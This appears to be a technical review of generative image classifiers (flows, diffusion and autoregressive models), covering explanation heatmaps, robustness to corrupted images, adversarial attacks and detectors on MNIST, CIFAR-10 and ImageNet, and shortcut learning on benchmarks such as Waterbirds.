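### Reading the latent space

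Mackowiak and colleagues argue that a flow classifier is explainable by design, because its decisions depend on distances that anyone can inspect. The simplest is the distance between two class means. If a flow puts the means of two equally common classes Δ standard deviations apart, we can calculate how much their Gaussians overlap, and therefore how uncertain the model should be on average when it chooses between them.

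They calculate the expected uncertainty between two classes as the share of a standard Gaussian that lies beyond Δ/2, where Δ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. For Δ = 4, the expected uncertainty is 2.3%. For tabby cat and tiger cat, they report 20%, which means Δ is only 1.7. Classes with similar meanings generally lie close together. Ardizzone and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the clusters for cars and trucks stayed connected.

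A ResNet also has a vector of weights for each class, but comparing these vectors wouldn't give an expected rate of confusion, because a ResNet has no density over its features. The flow's estimate is based on the assumption that real images are spread around their class mean as the Gaussian prescribes. One could check the estimate against the actual mistakes on test images, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

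Another way to explain a single decision is to plot it. The horizontal axis runs through the means of the two most probable classes, and the vertical axis shows the image's distance from that line, within the space spanned by the five most probable classes. Circles mark where 90% of each class should fall. An image is a clear case if it lies inside only one circle and ambiguous if it lies where they overlap.

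The plot correctly shows which of the top two means is nearer and by how much. It doesn't show how far the image is from the other three means, because it records the distance from the line but not the direction. It also leaves out every latent direction outside the space spanned by the five means. Those directions add the same amount to the squared distance from each of the five means, so they can't change which of these classes is chosen. But they affect the density, as does the Jacobian determinant, so an image can lie inside a circle and still be unfamiliar, or the reverse.

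To show a complete decision map, Mackowiak and colleagues also forced the means of ten classes into a plane and fine-tuned them. This version reached 90% accuracy on the ten classes, but its map doesn't describe the original model's decisions.

### Frogs made of texture

A flow can also run backwards, turning a point sampled from a class Gaussian into an image. When Ardizzone and colleagues did this for frogs, the images showed only textures, with no recognisable animal. They concluded that the model identifies frogs by texture alone, reasoning that a feature that never appears in the generated images does not raise the likelihood.

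This would be a useful discovery about the classifier, but the evidence for it is weak. The same study found signs that real images lie away from the learned class means. If they do, points drawn around those means come from regions where the flow had little training data, and the frogs may be missing only because the samples are poor. Giving the classifier pictures with a frog's outline and another animal's texture would test the claim directly.

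### Heatmaps that add up exactly

The most detailed explanation is a heatmap of the evidence for a class. The last step of the ImageNet flow, the discrete cosine transform, turns a 7 × 7 grid with 3,072 values at each position into the latent vector z. Mackowiak and colleagues apply the inverse transform to the difference between z and a class mean:

w = DCT⁻¹(z − μ_y)

The transform preserves distances, so the squared distance to the class mean is a sum over the 49 positions:

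‖z − μ_y‖² = Σ ‖w at position (k, l)‖²

The log-density under a class is minus half this distance plus a constant, so it splits over the positions too. To get the class probability, one still has to subtract a term S, the logarithm of the summed densities of all classes. S belongs to the whole image, and Mackowiak and colleagues divide it among the positions:

log q(y | x) = Σ [log-density at (k, l) under y − S at (k, l)]

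The sum is exact for any division of S, but the picture isn't. Suppose the grid has just two positions and there are two equally common classes:

| | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density under cat | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Log-density under dog | −11 | −5 | −16 |
| Cat heatmap, S divided evenly | −4.01 | 3.99 | −0.02 |
| Cat heatmap, S divided as −10 and −1.98 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Cat minus dog | 1 | 3 | 4 |

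Both cat heatmaps add up to −0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. But in the first, the left side is strong evidence against a cat and the right side is strong evidence for one, while the second shows almost nothing. Mackowiak and colleagues found that an even division made differences between classes hard to see, so they chose a formula that gave the best contrast. The difference between the heatmaps of two classes doesn't depend on this choice, because S cancels. In the example, the right side contributes three quarters of the evidence for a cat over a dog.

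The example explanations look sensible. In one photograph, the heatmaps locate a bow tie and sunglasses, while the evidence for a suit is spread over a large area. In another, a bird's head is evidence for a limpkin, and its feathers are evidence for an eagle or vulture.

Explanations of ordinary networks can also be exact. A ResNet-50 averages its final grid and then applies a linear layer, so each class score is the average of contributions from the grid's 49 positions. Class activation maps, a standard technique for these networks, display those contributions.

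### Does a position on the grid match a place in the image?

A heatmap is useful only if each position reflects the part of the image beneath it. But in principle, each position can depend on a window up to 538 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

For β of 4 or less, the flow's sensitivity falls to half its peak within a 64-pixel window. Mackowiak and colleagues call this almost as narrow as possible because they count six halvings of the image. But their own table lists five, from 224 pixels to 7, so each grid position covers 32 pixels. Even the narrowest window is therefore twice as wide as a heatmap cell.

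Flows with narrow windows produce more local heatmaps but are less accurate. The windows are wider at larger β, which makes it harder to link a heatmap to a specific location in the image.

Sensitivity also extends beyond the window. A square 64 pixels wide contains 8% of the image, and the pixels in the other 92% may together have a considerable effect even if each has little. Coupling blocks can also store information about one part of an image in another, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed for flows with horizontal masks.

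One could test the heatmaps directly by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the class probability falls more than it does when a random region of the same size is covered. A user study could test whether people who see the heatmaps get better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. Neither of the original IB-INN papers reports either kind of test.

Favero and colleagues explain their diffusion classifiers' decisions in another way. They add noise to a medical image, regenerate it under the opposite diagnosis and mark what has changed. In their examples, a melanoma's colour and intensity change so that it looks benign, and signs of fluid around the lungs recede. However, they strongly amplify the label's effect during generation, which the classifier doesn't do when diagnosing, so the marked changes may differ from the evidence behind the diagnosis.

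## Do flow classifiers withstand corrupted images and adversarial attacks?

Every IB-INN that Mackowiak and colleagues trained on ImageNet makes more mistakes on corrupted photographs than a ResNet-50. Adversarial attacks also fool these flows almost every time, although fooling the flows with the best density models takes image changes about twice as large. Experiments on handwritten digits had suggested that generative classifiers would do much better against both corruption and attacks.

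### Errors on corrupted photographs

A flow can flag many corrupted images as unusual, but someone with a slightly foggy photograph would rather have the right label. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how often their models still provide it, using the corrupted photographs from their detection tests, which come from a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich. The benchmark's summary score is the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption c, one adds up the classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

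corruption error(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average of a classifier's corruption errors over the 15 types of corruption. Lower is better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. If a classifier mislabels 60% of foggy images and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 75.

A classifier that makes more errors on clean images will usually make more on corrupted ones too. The relative version of the score therefore subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before comparing them. If those rates are 25% for the classifier and 40% for AlexNet, fog adds 35 points to the classifier's error rate and 40 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error is 87.5.

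| Model | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 98.5 | 116 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 92.5 | 119 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 88.2 | 117 |
| Flow, β = 16 | 84.9 | 115 |
| Flow, classification loss only | 83.4 | 114 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 109 |

At β = 1, the flow makes nearly as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet does, although it is much more accurate on clean ones. In earlier work, generative classifiers coped better with shifts in the data, but Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that this advantage doesn't carry over to ImageNet.

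Lower accuracy on clean images explains much of the difference between the flows, since their relative scores are far closer together than their plain ones. But all the flows still do worse than the ResNet on the relative scores. The flow trained only to classify is 5 points behind, and the density loss widens the gap by at most another 5. Flows with a low β may also make more errors because they respond mainly to fine local detail, which noise and blur destroy.

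A flow could still be the safer choice if its detector rejected the images that the flow would mislabel. Mackowiak and colleagues do not report the error rate on corrupted images that the detector accepts, which would test this.

### Why generative classifiers looked robust

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly in order to make a classifier mislabel it. For ordinary networks, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole network, and they limit the size of the change in one of three ways:

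- **L2 distance** is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values.
- **L∞ distance** is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- **L0 distance** is the number of changed pixels.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) start from the conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the thin region of image space that real images occupy. A generative classifier compares how well an image fits each class, so it should be hard to fool with an image that fits none of them. Successful attacks should also be detectable. If a slightly altered image of a cat gets the label "dog", an accurate model would give that image and label together an unusually low likelihood.

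Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, add that a model that learns what images of each class look like can check whether an image contains the features expected for a label, such as those of a bus. Earlier defences used a generative model to clean up the image and then passed it to an ordinary classifier, which remained as vulnerable as before.

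Their own model has one variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for each autoencoder's best reconstruction and compares how close these are to the image. The search tries 8,000 random starting points per class and refines the best one in 50 steps, so classification is slow. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can use whichever of many attacks works best on each image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

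| Model | No attack | L2 up to 1.5 | L∞ up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Network trained on adversarial examples | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative classifier, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The best defence until then had been a network that Madry and co-authors trained on adversarial examples. It resists the kind of change it was trained on but does badly when the attacker can alter a dozen pixels freely. The generative classifier is far better against L2 and L0 attacks. The adversarial examples that fool it often look ambiguous to people too, such as a shape between two digits.

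Against L∞ attacks, the plain generative classifier's accuracy drops to 8%. Rounding the pixels raises it to 77%, but also raises the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. The digit images consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, so rounding removes most small changes. The L∞ result therefore depends heavily on the data set and would not extend to photographs.

### A guarantee that flows don't share

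Schott and colleagues could also prove a minimum level of robustness, because their model measures distances in pixel space. Changing an image by an L2 distance of ε changes its distance to any fixed reconstruction by at most ε, so each class's score can change only gradually. Provided the search has found the best reconstructions, the smallest change that could alter the predicted digit is, on average, at least 0.69. The smallest successful attack had a median size of 2.3, so the true limit for a typical digit probably lies between 0.69 and 2.3.

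A flow measures distances in latent space, where a small change in pixels can become a large one. If a flow scores 3.5 bits per dimension, its log-density is +4.5 bits per dimension for pixel values from 0 to 1. A standard Gaussian contributes about −2 bits, so the log-determinant must contribute about 6.5, which means the flow stretches distances by a factor of about 90 on (geometric) average. An L2 change of 0.13, invisible on a CIFAR image, could then move the latent vector by about 12 standard deviations even in a random direction, and an attacker can choose the most damaging direction. Better density models tend to stretch distances more, because a higher density at the same latent position requires a larger determinant.

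Schott and colleagues also added a small constant to the likelihood of every class. Far from all the training data, the constant outweighs the likelihoods, so the class probabilities become equal. To test their model, they started from random noise and searched for images that it and other networks would label "1" with over 90% confidence. For the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the search found images that look nothing like a digit. Their own model never reached that confidence. The IB-INN has no such constant, so it can label a point far outside every class with near certainty.

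Neither group got a purely generative model to work well on photographs. A preliminary version of the model by Schott and colleagues reached 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they suggested trying faster or better generative models, such as flows. Li and colleagues stayed below 50% with two of their designs, so they tested on airplanes and frogs only. To handle all ten classes, they applied their generative classifiers to features from an ordinary network, VGG16, and reached about 90% accuracy.

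Li and colleagues' generative classifiers also had low accuracy under attack, even though they compared well with ordinary classifiers. On MNIST with L∞ changes of 0.3, a standard gradient attack reduced the accuracy of their four generative designs to between 2.3% and 29.7%. They stated that they were not claiming robustness to all possible attacks.

### A second look with stronger attacks

An attack may fail only because it was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. They substantially weakened all thirteen, including Li and colleagues' most robust design.

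They first found that this classifier was unreliable even without an attack. It relies on random sampling, and when it classified the same unaltered digit repeatedly, it was wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake.

Each class score in this design has four parts. One measures how well the model reconstructs the image, one measures how well it predicts the class label from the latent code, and two concern the probability of the code. Only the label-prediction part differed much between classes, and attacking it alone cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST (with an L∞ limit of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (8/255). Li and colleagues' detector caught only 20% of the attacked MNIST images and 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Another attack, which made an image's VGG16 features resemble those of an image from a different class, fooled both the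 CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector every time.

This undermines both the measured result and the original argument for robustness. The classifier was supposed to be robust because it compares how well an image fits each class, but here the terms that model the image hardly affected the decision.

Li and colleagues had checked whether their defence only made the gradients useless to an attacker, a common problem that can make a defence look stronger than it is. Attacks without access to the gradients did worse than attacks with them, which they took as a good sign. The later results show that a defence can pass this check and still fail against an attack aimed at its weakest part.

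Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks also work on Schott and colleagues' model. That model has no separate part for predicting the label, so the attacks would at least need changes.

### Flows on digits and on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on flow classifiers. They trained one with the reweighted loss, which is nearly the same as the loss of the ImageNet flow with β = 1. They paired this classifier with a detector that rejects images scoring above 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4 on CIFAR-10. The detector accepts all the MNIST test images but only 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

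Fetaya and colleagues used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows the network's gradients to find a small change that alters the label. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, starts from a different image that has the wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the wrong label throughout. They ran each attack against the classifier alone, and then against the classifier and detector together. The table shows how many attacks on the reweighted flow both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

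| Data and attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST, boundary | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67% | 100% |

An attack counted as successful only if it changed the image by an L2 distance of at most 1.5 on MNIST or 33/255 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 12 grey levels per pixel on MNIST but only 0.6 levels per colour value on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 flow therefore fails completely under much smaller changes than those allowed on MNIST.

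When the boundary attack is designed to evade the detector, it never succeeds on MNIST and always succeeds on CIFAR-10. The flow is still vulnerable on MNIST, because the simpler version of the same attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection for 43% of the digits. Undetected adversarial examples therefore exist for at least those digits, but the detector-evading version fails to find them.

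The choice of attack matters as much on CIFAR-10. Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would suggest that the detector stops at least 94% of attempts. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues didn't try the boundary attack.

### Blends of two images

To find out why digits and photographs differ, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes:

blend = α × second image + (1 − α) × first image

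They moved α from 0 to 1 in small steps and computed the likelihood of each blend. Both original images had to be correctly classified and pass the detector. A useful model should reject the blends in the middle, such as a half-transparent cat over a truck, because they are not natural photographs.

On MNIST, the likelihood fell between the two digits, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images, and every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed. The class probabilities changed smoothly from one class to the other.

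The boundary attack follows roughly this path. On CIFAR-10, it can start from a real image of the wrong class and approach the target without entering a region that the detector rejects, but on MNIST it has to cross such a region. The simpler attack can cross it because it ignores the detector on the way, which is why it sometimes succeeds.

Blending also lowers contrast, since an even blend of two unrelated images has half their average pixel variance. Flows trained on photographs give low-contrast images higher likelihoods, which could explain why the blends score so well. Fetaya and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that most of the uncertainty about a photograph remains once its class is known, because a cat, for example, could be anywhere in the image and in any pose, whereas a digit's class determines most of its pixels fairly well.

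They tested their explanation on their data set of digits pasted onto photographs. The flow classifies these images almost as well as plain digits, but blends of them behaved like blends of photographs, so hard-to-separate classes can't be the cause. The result fits their explanation, but it also fits the contrast explanation, because blending lowers the contrast of the backgrounds.

### A nearly perfect model that is easy to attack

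A better density model might seem to be the solution. Fetaya and colleagues prove that it need not be, using two artificial classes on nested shells. Points have d coordinates, both classes are equally common, and "uniform" means evenly spread over a region's volume:

- **Class 0** is uniform on a thin shell with radius between 1 and 1 + Δ, except that a small share λ₁ of its points lies inside the ball of radius 1.
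- **Class 1** is uniform on a distant shell with radius between 2 and 3, except that an even smaller share λ₂ lies inside the same ball.

The model describes class 1 perfectly but simplifies class 0, spreading its points uniformly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR image, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁸, the larger ball has 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 1.9 × 10¹³, times the volume of the inner one. The model therefore puts only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of class 0 inside the inner ball, while the true share is 10⁻⁴. The simplification causes this error even though it seems harmless, because practically all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies just under its surface.

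For a point inside the inner ball, the true probability of class 0 is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) = 10⁻⁴ / (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.9999

The model's probability is

1 / (1 + λ₂ × 1.01³⁰⁷²) ≈ 1 / (1 + 190,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

The model is thus almost certain of the wrong class. But only about one point in 20,000 lies in the inner ball, so the model's accuracy is nearly perfect. Its density is also very close to the true density. The KL divergence of the model from the data is about 0.0010 nats, and about 0.00005 nats in the other direction.

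Almost half of all points belong to class 0 and lie on the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly. An attacker can move any of these points into the inner ball with a shift of about 0.01. The correct label is still class 0, but the model now predicts class 1 with near certainty. The point's density under the model also rises by a factor of about 190,000, so a detector that rejects low-density points accepts it.

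A detector that also flags unusually high densities could catch the attack in this example, because hardly any genuine points have a density that high. The same test would help little on real photographs, because a factor of 190,000 in density changes the log-density by less than 18 bits, while the log-densities of ordinary images differ by hundreds of bits or more.

The construction works for any error tolerance and any attack distance, however small, if the number of dimensions is large enough. It rules out a general guarantee that an accurate generative classifier will withstand attacks or detect them. KL divergence averages over the data, so a rare region barely affects it, but in high dimensions a rare region can be within a tiny distance of half the data.

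The proof does not show that photographs have this structure. Real classes may not surround a small region in which the model is wrong, and a guarantee might still be possible for data with more favourable geometry. Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the weakness comes from the model or from the data.

### Attacks on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet flows with the Carlini–Wagner method, using 200 test images and a random wrong class as the target for each. They also ran a version that pushes the image's log-density toward the median of the training images to fool the two-sided detector. The results below are for attacks that only need the target class to lead by a small margin. The size of the change is averaged per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

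| Model | Change, classifier alone | Change, both | Detection (ROC-AUC), classifier alone | Detection (ROC-AUC), both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 91.7% | 75.3% |
| Flow, β = 2 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 77.3% | 36.8% |
| Flow, β = 4 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 49.9% | 35.6% |
| Flow, β = 16 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 72.7% | 50.4% |
| Flow, classification loss only | 0.007 | 0.009 | 56.3% | 53.5% |
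| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | – | – | – |

The attack on the classifier alone succeeded on every image for every model in the table. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that fooling the flows takes roughly twice the change to an image that fooling the ResNet takes. This holds at β = 1 and nearly at β = 2, but the advantage disappears by β = 16, where the flow's accuracy approaches the ResNet's. Even the larger change is about 4 grey levels out of 255, which is hard to see.

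(For attacks that demand a somewhat larger margin, the paper lists 0.08 for the ResNet, which would make it far more robust than any flow. This must be a misprint for 0.008, because forcing the ResNet to be as confident as possible in the wrong class takes a change of only 0.056.)

The twofold advantage is probably an overestimate. At β = 1 and β = 2, the flows assign the attacked images to the wrong class with practically 100% confidence, compared with an average of 67% for the ResNet, although the attack needed only a narrow lead. Moving such an image gradually back toward the original would make the change smaller, and the attack would still work until the wrong class lost its lead. The reported changes for these two flows are therefore larger than necessary, by an unknown amount. Mackowiak and colleagues also fixed the balance between a small change and a wrong label, whereas the standard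 method searches for the best setting.

But they conclude from the high confidence that the flows seem more vulnerable than the ResNet in this respect. A user who relies on the class probabilities would get no warning.

The density provides some warning of attacks. At β = 1, the detector separates attacked from normal images well, and it remains useful when the attack targets it. At β = 2, the flow that Mackowiak and colleagues prefer overall, an attack that targets the detector lowers the ROC-AUC to 36.8%, so attacked images look more typical than normal ones. In the altered images, the attack has added noise, which lowers the likelihood, and slightly reduced the contrast of the whole picture, which raises it again. Flows assign higher likelihood to low-contrast images, which also makes them overrate unfamiliar images.

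All these detection results come from the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, that attack evaded Fetaya and colleagues' detector only 6% of the time, but the boundary attack always evaded it. Mackowiak and colleagues did not try the boundary attack on ImageNet, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined do not include the IB-INN. The detection scores at β = 1 are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the detector would do against a determined attacker.

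## Do diffusion and autoregressive models make better generative classifiers?

Diffusion and autoregressive models classify photographs more accurately than a flow that also models density well, but they need far more computation per image. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compared all three kinds of model on 100 ImageNet classes. A diffusion model labelled 90.3% of the images correctly, an autoregressive model 89.3%, and the IB-INN with β = 1 only 51.1%, although the IB-INN figure looks too low. The diffusion model needed about 45,000 times as much computation as the flow. Some of these newer classifiers are also more robust to changes in the data, but this depends on the model and the data set.

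### Comparing denoising errors

To train a diffusion model, one mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

Here a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the class label, and predicts the noise. To classify an image, one tries every label and picks the one with the lowest error:

error(y) = average over t and ε of ‖predicted noise(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

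The right label should help the network a little, because the label "cat" makes it easier to tell fur from noise in a blurred shape. The network's denoising error corresponds to a reweighted bound on log p(x | y), so the classifier never computes the likelihood itself. It also estimates the average error from a limited number of random draws.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) use the same 100 noise draws for both labels when there are two classes. Suppose three draws give errors of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.02 under "cat", and 0.61, 0.17 and 0.03 under "dog". The error is lower under "cat" each time, by 0.01 or 0.02, although the errors vary by almost 0.6 between draws. With separate draws for each label, this variation could easily hide the difference.

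### Adding up token probabilities

An autoregressive model splits its input into a sequence of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood under a label is a sum:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens, y)

For text, Li, Kumar and Pathak put a special token for the class at the start of the sequence. All the words are already known, so a transformer computes every term for a label in a single pass. They then compare the totals across labels.

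Chen, Inouye and Gao classify images with visual autoregressive modelling (VAR). An encoder turns the image into a series of token maps, from coarse to fine, with 680 tokens in total. The model predicts each map from the coarser ones. The likelihood is exact for the tokens but not for the pixels, because the encoder discards some detail.

The tokens are also unstable. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added slight noise to the encoder's features, 69% of the tokens changed, although the reconstructed image looked almost the same. They therefore combined the likelihoods of several noisy versions of each image. With ten versions, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 83.3% to 88.3%.

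### The cost of trying every label

The IB-INN needs one pass to score all classes, whereas diffusion and VAR models need at least one pass per label because they take the label as an input.

| Classifier | What it computes | Passes for 100 classes | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-INN | Exact density of the noisy pixels | 1 | 9.2 |
| VAR, plain | Exact likelihood of the tokens | 100 | 14,105 |
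| VAR, improved | The same, for fewer labels | equivalent of 33 | 4,649 |
| Diffusion, 25 draws per label | Estimate of a bound | 2,500 | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, two stages | Estimate of a bound | about 3,600 | 415,056 |

The two-stage diffusion classifier spends its extra draws on the five most promising labels. The improved VAR classifier saves work in a similar way. It uses the first six token maps to cut the list to ten labels, then the full set of maps to cut it to three, and makes the more careful estimate from noisy versions only for those three. It needs 89 times less computation than the two-stage diffusion classifier, but still about 500 times more than the flow. With all thousand ImageNet classes, trying every label takes ten times as much computation.

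### An early result on CIFAR-10

Zimmermann and colleagues built the first strong classifier of this kind from a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models. Removing the randomness from the model's sampling process turns it into a continuous flow, whose likelihood is exact apart from numerical error. They first considered training one model per class, but each would have seen only a tenth of the data, and training was unstable. A single network with the label as an input worked much better.

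Its accuracy of 95.04% on CIFAR-10 was close to the 95.42% of an ordinary network, a WideResNet, even though its training loss had no classification term. Training for likelihood only weakly rewards learning the classes, but a strong enough network may learn them anyway.

The gain in accuracy brought little robustness. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the score-based model reached 76.2% and the WideResNet 74.4%. Without the three kinds of noise, the WideResNet did better, with 80.2% against 75.7%. If all 15 corruptions count equally, the score-based model reached about 78% on noisy images alone and the WideResNet about 51%. The score-based model's overall advantage therefore came entirely from noise, which it is trained to remove.

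Adversarial attacks fooled the model on all 216 test images, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value or an L2 distance of 0.5. A network trained for robustness kept more than 66% accuracy under the same limits. Zimmermann and colleagues used exact gradients for their attack, and a single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes.

They also repeated the blending experiment of Fetaya and colleagues and got the opposite result. Blends of two photographs had lower likelihoods than the originals. High likelihoods for blends therefore can't be the only reason generative classifiers are easy to attack. As one alternative, they mention that robustness may require a latent space with few dimensions. Their model has as many latent dimensions as pixel values, and so does every flow.

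### Learning past a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In the Waterbirds data set, most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can do well by relying on the background. A network that does this fails on a water bird photographed on land.

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested generative classifiers on five benchmarks with shortcuts or changes of setting. They used diffusion models for the four image benchmarks and an autoregressive model for the text benchmark. For comparison, they trained discriminative networks in the ordinary way and with three remedies. Two of these, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, use one network's mistakes to choose which examples to emphasize when training another. The third rebalances the classes. The researchers tuned every method on ordinary validation data, without using knowledge of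 the shift.

The first number in each pair in the table is accuracy on ordinary test data. The second is accuracy under the shift, measured on the group with the lowest accuracy, on a new setting, or on both together.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best remedy under the shift | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair; few blond men) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
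| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images; new years and regions) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under the shift every time, but its lead varied widely. It beat the best remedy by 46 points on Waterbirds and by half a point on CelebA. Compared with ordinary training on CivilComments, it was 8 points more accurate under the shift but 11 points less accurate on ordinary comments.

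A classifier can score higher under the shift because it is better in general or because it loses less accuracy when the data change. Li, Kumar and Pathak separated these causes by plotting accuracy under the shift against ordinary accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models had higher accuracy on both measures but lay on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, so their gain under the shift was about what their higher ordinary accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, they did better under the shift than discriminative models with the same ordinary accuracy, but their ordinary accuracy was no higher. Camelyon may belong with these two, though its results are noisy. None of the five benchmarks favoured discriminative training on both measures.

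Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to generative models continuing to learn from examples that a discriminative classifier already classifies confidently. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from an example shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the network can use the background to assign "water bird" a probability of 0.999, the example has almost no further influence, and training does little to teach the network what the bird looks like. A generative model must still predict the rest of the image, so its gradient doesn't vanish.

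They measured this on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, gradients from comments that fitted the shortcut faded quickly, while those from the exceptions started high and then faded too. In the generative model, gradients were similar for both groups and rose slightly during training.

Another of their experiments shows that lasting gradients aren't enough. They trained the same autoregressive model with the class token at the end of the text, so that it learned p(text) and then p(class | text). Modelling the text still supplied gradients, but accuracy on the worst-served group was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% from classification alone and far below the 61.4% with the class token at the start. The model apparently has to predict the text *from the label* to benefit.

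The study didn't include flows, but a hybrid flow also learns p(image) and p(class | image), the combination that failed. The IB-INN uses its class Gaussians for both, but its loss puts a large weight on p(class | image), and a shortcut can satisfy that part of the loss. The IB-INN might therefore lose some of the protection that plain class-conditional training gives.

Model size doesn't explain the results well. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was smaller. The image encoder complicates the comparison more, because it was pretrained on other data. With a simple encoder fitted to each data set instead, accuracy under the shift fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, still far above the discriminative results, and rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon.

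### When the shortcut wins

To find out when generative training helps, Li, Kumar and Pathak built an artificial problem with two classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Each input has a core feature with mean y and standard deviation σ, a shortcut feature that agrees with y 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class, using the same covariance for both.

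Discriminant analysis weights a feature by the gap between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For σ = 0.15, the core feature of a typical example adds 2 / 0.15², or about 89, to the log-odds. The shortcut adds or subtracts only 4.4, whatever its scale, because it sometimes disagrees with the label and so has a large variance. It therefore has little effect on the classifier's predictions. In the experiments this happened with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands.

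For σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6. A shortcut that points the wrong way nearly cancels this contribution, and the classifier would get about 37% of such cases wrong even with perfectly estimated means and variances. At this σ, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. Logistic regression also did better on both when the noise features had low variance, since there was little noise to overfit. Generative training thus favours the most *consistent* feature, which is the right one only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

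### The same photographs for all three models

Chen, Inouye and Gao extended their comparison from ImageNet to five test sets with shifted distributions. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

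| Model | ImageNet, 100 classes | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| IB-INN, β = 1 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
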